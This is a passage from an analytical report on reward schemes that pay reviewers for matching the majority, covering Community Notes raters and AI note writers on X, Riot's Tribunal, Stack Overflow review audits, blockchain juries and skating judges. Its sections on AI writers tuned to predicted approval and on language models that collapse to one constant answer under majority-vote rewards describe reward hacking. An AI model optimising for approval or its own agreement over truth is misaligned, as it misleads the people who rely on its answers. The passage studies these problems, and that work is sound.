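Wider display may itself have changed the ratings. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs studied 43,782 notes that became visible between December 2022 and June 2024, counting ratings in 15-minute intervals for four hours before and after each note became visible. The number of ratings jumped by 39% at that point. The jump was 90% for notes that later lost their Helpful status and 17% for notes that kept it.

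The researchers then grouped raters by how similar their past ratings were to those of the note's author. Similar raters and the large middle group moved towards the visible verdict, while dissimilar raters moved away from it. Positive ratings minus negative ones rose by 0.148 per interval among similar raters and by 0.139 in the middle group, but fell by 0.032 among dissimilar raters. The fall was much larger for notes that eventually disappeared (0.083) than for those that stayed up (0.011).

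This happened without a reward for agreement, since a rating normally counts towards a person's record only if they give it before the note has a status. It suggests that seeing a note's status doesn't by itself make opponents conform. If dissenters do conform on undecided notes, the reward is a more plausible reason than deference. But the people who rate a public note are often not the ones who rated it earlier, and someone who sees it under a favourite politician's post may already be annoyed.

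Chuai and colleagues think ideology or strategy explains most disappearances better than poor note quality does. One reason is that dissimilar raters became more negative even about notes that cited high-quality sources. This is suggestive, but a note can cite a good source and still be irrelevant. They also reran the algorithm without dissimilar raters, which is weaker evidence because removing the most likely critics would raise almost any note's score.

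Some of the opposition was organised. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra campaigned against a displayed note, and the Tow Center's investigation in Columbia Journalism Review found at least twenty other cases in which it or another channel asked subscribers to mark notes on the channel's posts as unhelpful. The rating data can't show how many dissimilar raters were following instructions and how many simply disagreed.

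People also do not conform to the majority when nothing depends on their answer. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) examines the Reddit community Am I the Asshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. After 18 hours, the community displays the judgement whose comments have received the most upvotes. The researchers analysed about four million comments in 4,695 discussions to see whether later judgements moved towards the displayed one.

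Overall disagreement stayed about the same after the verdict appeared. New commenters gave the same judgement as the verdict somewhat more often than people had just before when it concerned only the person who had posted the story, but less often when it blamed or cleared everyone involved. More people also commented without judging anyone. Goglia and colleagues describe the overall pattern as anti-conformity, but "no consistent conformity" fits these mixed results better.

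They also warn that the verdict may not have caused the changes. Only about 1% of users gave a new judgement after it appeared, so the study compares early commenters with a different group of late ones. A moral quarrel among anonymous strangers is also very different from a rating that affects someone's access to a programme. The study is most useful as a warning against assuming that people online will follow a majority just because they know its view.

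### Isolating the incentive

The December extension is a better natural experiment than the October cutoff. Existing contributors were exempt if they had a Writing Impact of at least 1, which they could earn with one Helpful note. For example, two early contributors with low Rating Impact might each have written one note. If one note scored 0.41 and became Helpful, its author kept permission to write, while the other author, whose note scored 0.39 and stayed at Needs More Ratings, now had to earn five points by matching verdicts. The two contributors are probably similar in most other ways.

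Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, compared authors whose first notes scored just above and just below the same 0.4 threshold, and found that having the note published made them 5% more likely to write another. To test for conformity, a researcher could compare how the two groups' ratings changed after 21 December. If the requirement matters, authors who narrowly missed the threshold should start to match verdicts more often than those who narrowly passed, and the difference should shrink once they reach five points. Comparing changes would also remove any lasting effect of having a note published. The main difficulty is that few notes got near the threshold in 2022, so the groups might be too small.

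X could get a clearer answer by randomising the reward. It would exclude a random half of ratings from Rating Impact and the rater helpfulness score, and tell raters before each rating whether it would count. Every rating would still help decide the note's status, so raters who care about publishing the right notes would have the same reason to be honest in both cases. X would also need to assign notes at random and record when raters skip one. Otherwise, raters could use their scored ratings only on easy notes.

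This design compares the same people judging similar notes in the same week under the same algorithm. To keep the target fixed, X would compare each rating with a verdict calculated from a separate group of raters whose ratings are never scored. X also would not rely on changes in the estimated factors, because these factors change whenever the pool of raters changes.

Higher agreement among scored ratings would not prove conformity. People may open more links and think harder when a rating counts, and careful raters tend to agree more because they make fewer mistakes. To distinguish care from conformity, the experiment needs some notes on which the popular answer is wrong. Independent experts could identify notes that look convincing but misread their source. Extra care should make scored ratings of those notes more critical, while conformity should make them more favourable.

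X wouldn't need many ratings to detect a modest effect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4, about 1,000 independent ratings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05. X would need several times as many because ratings by the same person or of the same note aren't independent, but Community Notes averaged roughly 100,000 ratings a day over its first five years.

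## What happens when AI systems are rewarded for the group's approval?

X has published the goals of its busiest AI note writer, its own Community Writer, along with the program's code and prompts, whereas nobody can observe what a human rater is trying to achieve. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) argued for putting human and AI notes in a single pool and letting people decide which ones to show, and X opened Community Notes to developers' programs that September. Miller and colleagues at X describe the Community Writer and the rules for AI writers as of June 2026.

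### How AI writers earn their quota

A new AI writer starts with trial notes that nobody rates, and X checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have links that load, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a language model that X trained on past verdicts and raters' comments to predict whether raters will find that a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. This standard is fairly low, since only 30% of the notes have to score above the 20th percentile of Helpful notes. No more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, five failed the ClaimOpinion check and 32 later published notes for rating.

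From then on, the number of notes a program may submit depends on its hit rate:

(H − N) / (H + N + U)

Here H, N and U are the numbers of its recent notes that are Helpful, Not Helpful and undecided. When X calculates the rate over two weeks, it leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers don't suffer for choosing posts that few people saw. The quota rises much faster than the hit rate. The last column of this table assumes that every note counts:

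| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

Undecided notes lower an AI writer's hit rate, but X ignores them when it scores human raters. Suppose a program has a hit rate of 20% on celebrity gossip and medical myths, and its operator then devotes a fifth of its notes to election rumours that raters never agree on. If each of those notes gets at least ten ratings, the hit rate falls to 16% and the quota drops from 500 notes a day to 260. The operator could restore the quota by no longer writing about elections.

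### Choosing, filtering and deleting notes

X supplies AI writers with lists of posts that users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether a post is true. In June 2026, the largest list contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer's Notable Post Model, which predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note, kept 17% of them. The program drafted notes for 76,787 posts, submitted notes on 8,981 and succeeded on 946.

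The drafts come from two versions of Grok, one of which X trained further on what raters had found helpful. Each version can produce up to three drafts, and the Community Writer keeps the one with the highest ClaimOpinion score. More filters are then meant to predict the verdict, including a Grok model that X trained for the purpose and a filter that compares the draft with the program's 100 latest Helpful notes and 100 latest failures.

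Selection continues after people start rating. Every 60 seconds, a Deletion Model checks how raters on each side and in the middle have responded. It can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks very unlikely to become Helpful. This saves volunteers a lot of work. In June, the Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of Helpful notes. However, three early raters may be unrepresentative, and better-informed raters who arrive later can't rescue a deleted note. X has also tried revising notes instead of deleting them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, in which Grok rewrites a draft in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

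Nearly all of these steps optimise for expected approval, but a few check accuracy separately. The drafting models search for evidence and can decline to write if they find too little. For posts with images or video, a Screenshot Rejector compares the post with screenshots of the pages that the note cites. For example, a note that says a photo is old must cite a page that shows the same photo. The link check for new writers is much weaker and only confirms that a page loads. None of these checks changes the hit rate, so raters' approval of a note still raises the quota and their rejection lowers it, whether or not the note is true.

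Notes that win approval can still be accurate. In a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Matthew Allen and others found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But the study covered only one subject and predates AI writers, which select for approval far more intensively than a volunteer could.

Mistakes by filters like the Notable Post Model can also go unnoticed. If the model wrongly rejects a post, the Community Writer submits no note, so there are no ratings to reveal the error. X reduces this problem by also training the model on the outcomes of notes written by people. On the largest list, the filter discarded about a quarter of the posts on which a human's note became Helpful. Human writers therefore supply evidence the program would otherwise lack, but only as long as they keep writing notes.

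### Are the AI notes better?

AI notes certainly succeed more often. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, compared 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts with 392,451 notes by people. The notes dated from September 2025 to March 2026. Of the AI notes, 18.0% became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of the human ones. Purnell also calculated a "verdict success rate", which leaves out undecided notes:

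Helpful / (Helpful + Not Helpful)

By this measure AI writers scored 88.8% and humans 68.5%.

Purnell treats the verdict success rate as a sign of quality. The rate counts only notes that reached a verdict, because a note with too few ratings hasn't had a fair chance. But this also excludes notes that had plenty of ratings and divided the raters. A writer with five Helpful notes, none Not Helpful and 95 undecided would score 100%. Purnell estimates that 6,193 of 7,040 neglected AI notes would have earned a Helpful verdict if enough people had rated them. That is probably too optimistic, since it assumes these notes would do as well as the ones that reached a verdict.

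Neither figure measures truth. If both political camps believe the same myth, a note that corrects it could fail on both measures while a note that repeats it does well. A true note can also deserve to fail, like the AI note Purnell describes that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Among raters who marked AI notes Not Helpful, 50.6% said the note wasn't needed, compared with 42.4% for human notes.

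AI writers might succeed more often because their notes are better, because they write about easier posts, or because their wording suits the raters. Purnell sorted notes by topic using keywords and found that AI writers succeeded more often in every main category, including politics (15.8% against 5.7%). A preference for uncontroversial topics therefore can't explain the whole gap, but AI writers might still choose easier posts within a category as broad as politics.

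The choice of posts seems to matter a great deal to how often notes become Helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months from November 2025. They compared its 1,614 notes with the 1,332 human notes on the same posts, though only about half of those posts had a human note. The human notes became Helpful 18.0% of the time, twice the rate for human notes in general and the same as the rate for AI notes in Purnell's data. People therefore seem to do about as well as AI writers on the sort of post that AI writers choose.

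Li and Bakker's own AI notes became Helpful only 13.1% of the time, but they were at a disadvantage. X lets AI writers see a post only after enough users have flagged it. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI one. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings and AI notes only 22. To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the results using only people who had rated every note on a post:

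| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Became Helpful, all notes (Purnell) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Became Helpful, posts chosen by one AI writer (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Became Helpful, common raters only (Li and Bakker) | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Average helpfulness score, common raters only (Li and Bakker) | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Few notes became Helpful in the recalculation because each had far fewer ratings, and the difference between AI and human notes in how often they did could be due to chance. The difference in their scores probably isn't due to chance (adjusted p = 0.010), but it is small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time.

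It is much harder to tell better research from more agreeable wording. Raters who found some merit in a note were more likely to praise its sources if an AI had written it (58.2%, against 51.2% for human notes). Raters with complaints were less likely to call an AI note argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%), but they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%).

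Li and Bakker also looked up outside ratings of the websites that each note cited. The AI notes' sources averaged 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for the human notes' sources. This measure doesn't depend on raters' opinions of the notes, and it suggests that the AI notes were better researched. However, the outside ratings covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links, and a note can misrepresent a reliable source.

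Li and Bakker's AI writer was instructed to use sources from across the political spectrum so that both sides would accept its notes. This could make a note fairer, or only more popular. To find out which, researchers could show raters versions of a note with the same facts and sources but different wording, and ask independent experts to check the facts.

### What AI writers can't get past the raters

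AI writers have taken over much of the programme in about a year. In late 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes that became visible each day. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, 59% of the posts with a Helpful note had at least one written by an AI.

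Indicator attributed this growth to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X therefore sets the rules for AI writers and operates the most successful ones. But the Community Writer has to meet the same quota as its competitors, and people still rate its notes.

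DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, built a bot that answers requests for notes about US elections. She approves each note before the bot submits it. Finding the facts proved harder than expected, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often explain incidents on Facebook or X, where the bot can't necessarily read them. When it can't, it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has said. On election day, officials may be too busy to publish an explanation.

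Even an accurate and neutral note may not win approval. DiResta's example is the Spencer Pratt rumour, which neither AI nor human writers managed to correct. The rumour began when an influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating the results. Better research was unlikely to help, because the Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials had all publicly disputed the allegations. DiResta still thinks a crowd's correction can persuade people who distrust official sources, but the agreement that makes a note credible to them is hardest to get on intensely partisan subjects.

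Writing more notes hasn't solved this problem. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of Helpful notes by 86% since they joined. Yet *The Straits Times' X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) describes a study by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. In the study, 93.1% of false claims about the midterm elections had no visible note. That figure alone doesn't show how many claims lacked one because raters disagreed and how many because nobody wrote or rated a note in time.

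### Language models that learn to agree with themselves

Some developers train language models with a more direct reward for agreement. To teach a model mathematics, a developer normally rewards answers that match an answer key. Without a key, the developer can have the model answer each question many times and reward the most common answer. This is a sensible substitute at first, because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

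Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this on a model with seven billion parameters, taking 32 answers to each question. They trained a version of the model on each of three problem sets. At its peak, each version was about twice as accurate as the original model on tests it hadn't seen. On two of the sets, the method matched training with true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model now produced near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, an uninformative equilibrium.

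In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a smaller model ended up answering 0 to science questions regardless of the question. After 846 steps, its working on a question about a sugar solution contained the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. All of its attempts gave the same answer, so they all earned the full reward.

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. If it makes 32 attempts and is rewarded for matching the majority, the wrong answer will win the vote more than 80% of the time, and each win makes the model more likely to give that answer again. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer tends towards 1 whether or not it is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked the share of attempts that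 matched the majority as a model trained on competition mathematics. This share rose much faster when the rewards were based on majority votes than when they were based on the true answers.

Even so, the method often works surprisingly well. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of questions. Training adjusts the same parameters for every question in a batch, and the reward on any one question accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. Correct rewards tend to push the parameters in a common direction, while mistaken ones push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined adjustment still favoured the correct answer on 82% of them.

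As with human ratings, mistakes stop cancelling out if they have something in common. Wilson and colleagues could reverse up to 30% of the true labels at random without changing the direction of training, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed that direction. Even without these rule-based reversals, training with true answers still gave better results in the end.

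Shafayat and colleagues found that a developer can avoid the collapse by testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers and stopping training when accuracy peaks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead uses rephrased versions of each question to check the model's answers. In tests on three models, this kept accuracy stable where plain majority voting led to a sharp decline. But a model that answers 0 to every question would also answer 0 to the rephrased versions, so rephrasing seems to make the collapse less likely without removing the reward for it.

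X's AI writers can't succeed just by agreeing with themselves as long as people rate their notes. Purnell, however, proposes relieving the shortage of human raters by adding AI raters, which would be clearly labeled and carry less weight than people. These raters would learn from past human ratings, as the Community Writer already does, so the writers and raters would probably make some of the same mistakes. Adding more AI raters wouldn't cancel those mistakes out.

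## What happened on other platforms that rewarded or tested reviewers?

In 2011, a decade before Community Notes, the video game company Riot Games was receiving tens of thousands of complaints a day about League of Legends players who insulted others, sabotaged their own team or abandoned matches. That May, it opened the Tribunal, where experienced players read the evidence against an accused player and voted to punish or pardon them. Riot set out to reward voters who agreed with the group's verdict.

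Kotaku described the planned rules a few months before the Tribunal launched. Judges would receive random cases, spend at least 60 seconds on each, and be unable to contact other judges within the system. They could skip a case. They would earn influence points, a currency that buys new characters and equipment, only when they voted with the majority. Riot would assume the majority was right, and people who consistently voted in the minority would lose the right to judge. Tribunal judges therefore had the same reason as Community Notes raters to predict the verdict, and they also earned in-game currency for predicting it correctly.

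### What a high punishment rate can show

Tribunal verdicts may have been easy to guess. KitGuru's *Less than 10 per cent of LoL tribunal cases end in pardon* reports that Reddit user PersianMG counted North American cases and found that 92.7% ended in punishment. Anyone who always voted to punish would have matched the verdict at that same rate without reading the cases.

At that rate, the reward could also tempt careful judges to vote against their own reading of the evidence. Suppose 92.7% of accused players are guilty, a judge is right 85% of the time, and the majority is almost always right. Even when this judge reads the evidence as pointing to innocence, there is a 69% chance the player is guilty, so a vote to punish is more likely to earn the reward.

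Another count gives a much lower punishment rate. *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014) reproduces statistics that a player compiled from a large number of cases. Judges punished 62% of players who had never typed "noob" (an insult for an unskilled player), about 75% of those who had typed it one to eight times, and about 85% of those who had typed it more often. Since 31% of reported players used the word, the overall rate must have been about two-thirds. If two-thirds of players were guilty, the same judge would do better by pardoning someone who looked innocent, because that person would be innocent 74% of the time. So it is unclear how strong the incentive to punish everyone was.

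Even the higher rate wouldn't prove that judges were gaming the system, because Riot sent them only the worst-looking cases. Blackburn and Kwak (2014) explain in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* that a player came before the Tribunal after hundreds of reports over dozens of matches. Riot then built a case from up to five of the reported matches, chosen at random. If a player was abusive in a third of the reported matches, a five-match case would still include at least one abusive match 87% of the time, so honest judges could easily punish most of the players they saw.

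People also voted heavily for punishment when they apparently had nothing to gain. *When Code Governs Community* (Kou and Gui, 2017) describes an experiment in which a Riot employee asked players on the public forum to review a punishment that the Tribunal had already given. Of the 6,961 people who voted, 5,813 (84%) wanted to punish the player, though they could not earn influence points by agreeing with the Tribunal. This was only one case, however, and the voters knew the Tribunal's verdict.

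Blackburn and Kwak found that verdicts were also fairly predictable from the contents of a case. They trained a program on the Tribunal's records, which included 1.46 million cases. Given one punished player and one pardoned player, the program correctly identified which was which about 80% of the time. Its accuracy was 72% when it used only information about the reports, such as how many came from the accused player's teammates. This doesn't show how the judges made their decisions. Judges in a hurry could probably have used the same clues, but honest judges would also produce predictable verdicts if abusive players tend to attract more reports.

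A single vote was unlikely to change the outcome. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) reports roughly 100 to 150 voters per case. Even a small reward could therefore outweigh a judge's concern for justice, as in the large committees that Midjord and colleagues studied.

### From currency to accuracy scores

Riot decided to stop paying judges at the end of September 2012. In *New Tribunal Features*, the fan writer Moobeat quotes the announcement by Jeffrey Lin, who designed Riot's player behaviour systems and posted as Lyte. Lin wrote that most judges didn't come for the currency, which was a trivial amount. Those who came only for it "tend to be the least accurate", while those who wanted to improve the community were the most accurate.

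The Tribunal counted a vote as correct if it agreed with the majority, as Kou and Gui explain. If Lin used "accurate" in the same sense, the judges with the strongest incentive to match the majority were the worst at it. One explanation is that they voted to punish every time. That strategy would be right as often as the Tribunal punished players. If the rate was 67%, a judge who read the cases could easily do better, but if it was 93%, almost nobody could. Lin's finding therefore suggests carelessness more than skilful prediction, though the announcement gave no figures and didn't explain how Riot knew why people had come.

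Riot replaced the currency with two features. The Justice Review showed judges the results of their past cases and their longest run of correct votes. The Halls of Justice was a leaderboard of the top 1,000 judges, with bonus points for long runs. Riot still rewarded judges for agreeing with the majority.

The bonus for long runs would have made safe votes even more attractive. A judge who matches the verdict 93% of the time has a 48% chance of matching it ten times in a row, compared with 11% for a judge who matches it 80% of the time. Skipped cases didn't count, so judges could also protect a run by skipping any case they were unsure about.

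Riot took both features down soon after their release. Surrender at 20's *Justice Review is back!* reports that the accuracy record returned in October with every judge's rating reset to 1,200, but the leaderboard wasn't ready. According to Kou and Gui, the Justice Review later ranked people by how many cases they had judged and how often they had agreed with the majority.

Lin described the change as a large experiment. Riot planned to measure whether fewer people judged cases, whether accuracy rose, and whether the Tribunal got better at removing abusive players. The results could have shown whether the reward affected votes, but accuracy could have risen either because reviewers read cases more carefully or because they got better at guessing the majority vote.

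Riot also made the Tribunal less lenient at about the same time. Lin explained in the October announcement that it rarely banned innocent players but more often let guilty ones go. Suppose the old rule required 60% of votes for a punishment and the new one required 50%. If 55% of judges voted to punish in a case, they would have counted as wrong in September and right in October. Riot could have avoided this problem by comparing how often individual judges voted to punish before and after the payments stopped. Outsiders couldn't do this from the records Blackburn and Kwak collected, which give the verdict and whether the majority was narrow, strong or overwhelming.

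### What the judges said

Kou and Nardi interviewed 37 players between October 2011 and December 2013, including 11 who had judged cases. Judges said they wanted to help the community, and one who took the maximum number of cases every day said they enjoyed it. In *The rise and fall of moral labor in an online game community*, Kou and Gui also found that players contributed willingly "regardless of rewards".

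The comments under Moobeat's report are more mixed. Several people said they would stop judging if they no longer received the currency. Another said they had come for the currency but tried to judge fairly so that they didn't ban anyone by accident. A reward can evidently attract people without making them vote dishonestly.

None of this shows how many judges voted against their own opinion. Kou and Nardi asked people why they judged cases and how they recognised disruptive behaviour. They recruited many interviewees through the game and its official forum, where enthusiasts are easiest to find. People may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they punished someone they thought was innocent.

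The forum discussions suggest that a judge might also have voted with the majority because they had come to share its view. New judges asked for advice on confusing cases, such as a player whose only offence was to type "gg noobs" ("good game, noobs") at the end of a match. Others explained that this was like insulting a beaten opponent while shaking hands.

Riot wanted this to happen. A Tribunal designer told Kou and Nardi that the company used the votes partly to learn what behaviour its players considered acceptable. For that purpose, the majority's opinion is a reasonable target, and a good judge is one who knows it well. But the votes would mislead Riot if judges punished swearing only because they expected others to object to it. Riot would then learn what players thought the community's standards were, which could be stricter than the standards most of them held.

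### Why the Tribunal closed

Riot put the Tribunal into what it called maintenance mode in the spring of 2014 and replaced it with an automated system. Its official reason was that the new system was faster and could restrict or ban players within a few hours. A year later, Lin gave three reasons (Kotaku, 2015). The Tribunal was too slow for players to connect the punishment with what they had done, it worked only in English, and its judges had become biased towards punishment because they saw only bad behaviour.

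The language reason is hard to reconcile with the 220,614 cases that Kwak and colleagues collected from a Korean Tribunal that opened in November 2012. The bias is more interesting because it could explain the high punishment rate without rewards. After reading a hundred abusive chat logs, a judge might honestly start to see abuse everywhere. Lin didn't mention strategic voting.

Riot used the Tribunal's records, along with players' reports and compliments, to build the machine-learning system that replaced it. If the judges were too harsh, the new system may have learned to be too harsh as well.

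Many players disliked the change. Kou and Gui found 159 forum threads about the Tribunal from the automated period, and in 117 of them players asked Riot to let them judge cases again. Players complained that software couldn't understand context and that people could avoid punishment by sabotaging a match silently. Kou and Gui found the threads by searching for "Tribunal", so they probably overrepresent people who missed it. Lin promised in 2015 that the Tribunal would return, but First Person Scholar's *Judge Not, Lest Ye Be Judged?* later noted that it had been "down for maintenance" for years.

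### Three other ways to set the target

One reader of Moobeat's report suggested that Riot should reward judges for matching Riot's decision instead of the majority's. Other platforms have measured reviewers against several standards. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, gives its reviewers hidden tests. UMA and Kleros, two systems for settling disputes on blockchains, reward people who vote with the majority. Companies that employ content moderators have an auditor check some of the moderators' decisions.

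| System | Who sets the target | What reviewers can know in advance | What they can lose | Evidence that reports changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | The majority of judges | Most cases end in punishment | Currency (until 2012), accuracy score, the right to judge | Riot's remark that people who came for currency were less accurate |
| Stack Overflow | Past votes, moderators, or a program that writes nonsense | Signs that an item is a test | Access to reviewing | Moderators' accounts of careless reviewers who improved |
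| UMA and Kleros | The majority of voters | Public arguments, and sometimes how large holders lean | Tokens | Published votes, but no record of private opinions |
| Paid moderation | An auditor | The written rules and the auditor's habits | Accuracy score, and sometimes the job | Workers' accounts of pressure on auditors |

### Stack Overflow's hidden tests

Experienced users of Stack Overflow review new posts and edits, and some of them used to approve everything. Stack Exchange, which runs the site, explains in a user guide that it now mixes tests into the ordinary reviews. To test reviewers of edits, a program inserts random words into a post, and the reviewer should reject the change. To test reviewers of posts, the software picks either a post already deleted as spam or very poor, or one with many upvotes and no downvotes.

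A nonsense edit is bad regardless of anyone's opinion, but Stack Exchange's tests on posts check whether a reviewer agrees with an earlier judgement, which could be wrong. Stack Exchange acknowledges that people sometimes vote for bad posts, and that its software then treats approval as the correct answer.

Some tests were very unreliable. Chris S, a moderator on Server Fault, a related site for system administrators, reported that more than half of reviewers failed the tests in some areas and that many of those tests could reasonably be answered either way. Several types of review based the correct answer solely on a moderator's action, and Chris S pointed out that moderators "can be fickle at times".

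Failing one review test normally led only to a warning, but on Server Fault in 2014 a fourth failure within 30 days led to a two-day ban. A careful reviewer who took eight tests in 30 days, each with a 50% chance of failure, would have had a 64% chance of being banned.

Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. Stack Exchange doesn't mind if they do so by looking up the original post, because by then they have paid attention to it. But they can spot some tests without reading anything. In *Why are review audits so slow?* (2014), a Server Fault user called kasperd noticed that the nonsense edits took longer to load, so someone could approve everything until they hit a delay, and then reject. The moderator voretaq7 replied that tests with good edits were also slow, but agreed that people could pay attention only after a delay. If one item in twenty were a test, such a reviewer could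 have a perfect record after reading 5% of the items. Reviewers could also skip any item they suspected was a test, because skipping one didn't count as a failure.

The tests also caused problems for honest reviewers. In a comment on Stack Exchange's guide, one reviewer described immediately failing a test after opening the menu for closing a question, just to see why other people wanted to close it. Another user replied that reviewers should form their opinions independently. A third user found the warnings so condescending that they stopped reviewing.

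Still, the results impressed moderators. They saw people who had approved every edit get banned and return as good reviewers, and they found that most others who had been reviewing carelessly for badges stopped. This is better evidence of changed reports than anything from the Tribunal, because the nonsense edits had a clear right answer. But it shows only that tests can make careless people read, not whether reviewers became more willing to disagree with a popular opinion. Tests based on past votes could easily make them less willing.

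### Votes that settle money

UMA and Kleros reward agreement more directly. In Kleros, people deposit tokens for a chance to serve on a jury. Jurors who vote against the final ruling lose some of their tokens to those who voted for it. The losing party can appeal to a larger jury, so jurors have to consider how both current and later jurors might vote.

UMA's best-known use is on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Someone proposes the result of a bet and puts up a deposit. If a dispute over the result goes far enough, UMA token holders vote on the answer, with votes weighted by the tokens they have deposited. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their deposited tokens to the majority. UMA hides the votes until voting ends, but holders can discuss the case in public beforehand.

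In March 2025, Polymarket's users had about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. UMA's voters settled the bet as "yes", although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. One large holder reportedly voted with about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Polymarket told users that the result contradicted its own guidance but refused to give refunds.

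Strategic conformity may have contributed to this result, but probably not much. A small holder who expected "yes" to win stood to lose tokens by voting "no". UMA originally set the penalty at 0.1% of a voter's deposit, though, so someone who had deposited $100,000 in tokens would lose only $100. A voter who had also bet $10,000 on the answer would care far more about the bet. The published votes don't show how many people followed the expected majority, had money on the result, or sincerely thought the bet's wording justified a "yes".

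UMA responded in August 2025 by limiting who could propose results for Polymarket's bets. The approved list included people with a long record of proposals that matched the final result. This should prevent some careless proposals and needless disputes, but token holders still vote on the remaining disputes and still gain by joining the majority. In September, Polymarket began taking the results of bets on asset prices from Chainlink, a service that supplies market data. Bets on the price of Bitcoin can be settled this way without a vote, but a data service can't settle a disagreement about what counts as a deal.

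### Moderators who answer to an auditor

Paid moderators have the most to lose. Casey Newton's article *The Trauma Floor* (The Verge, 2019) described Facebook moderators in Phoenix, Arizona, who worked for the contractor Cognizant. Auditors checked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and the target was 95% accuracy. Workers told Newton that a moderator could lose their job over a few errors in a week.

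Accuracy here meant agreement with the auditor. One worker pointed out that if a moderator and an auditor both allowed an obvious drug advertisement, the company would record a correct decision. A moderator can probably learn one auditor's habits more easily than the opinions of a hundred strangers. If they know the auditor is strict about nudity, they can raise their score by removing pictures they think the rules allow.

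Moderators can also argue with an auditor, which they can't do with an anonymous majority. Newton reported that moderators regularly asked auditors to reverse their marks, and that some confronted an auditor in the car park. If the auditor gives in, the moderator's accuracy score rises even though their decision about the post hasn't changed.

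## How do sports judges, forecasters and ranked institutions respond to similar pressure?

People who understand an audit can try to match its target, move the target, or change the data behind it. Figure-skating judges mostly try to match the target. Nobody can look up the correct score for a performance, so the International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's global governing body, compares each judge's scores with those of the rest of the panel.

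Lee (2004), in *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, argued that this comparison makes judges avoid outlying scores, a habit Lee called outlier aversion. Lee tested the idea by following individual judges through a competition. Moving closer to the panel after straying from it would suggest that a judge wants a safe record of agreement, since a judge who cares only about accuracy has no reason to do so. *Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007), a later version that covers the World Championships from 2001 to 2003, found that judges adjusted their scores to reach a target level of agreement.

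A judge who sees that they were harsher than everyone else may honestly decide that they were too harsh, which could explain some of this. Lee's other test helps assess this explanation. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the ISU hid which judge had given which score and randomly chose whose scores would count. *Outlier Aversion in Evaluating Performance* (2004) treats the change as a natural experiment and finds that the spread of scores depended on how the ISU assessed its judges. But anonymity also made it harder for national federations to punish a disloyal judge, so judges had two reasons to score differently.

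Judges also converge when nobody rewards them for it. Cheng and Gonzalez, in *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating*, summarise research in which gymnastics judges adapted to their colleagues' scores, and synchronised-swimming judges who knew their colleagues' scores later deviated less from the average. Courty, in *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, found that skating judges rely on first-round results when they score the second round, although their instructions forbid it. Nine judges who all rely on the same first-round results will tend to agree in the second round, however the ISU treats outliers.

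### Bias that stays inside the limits

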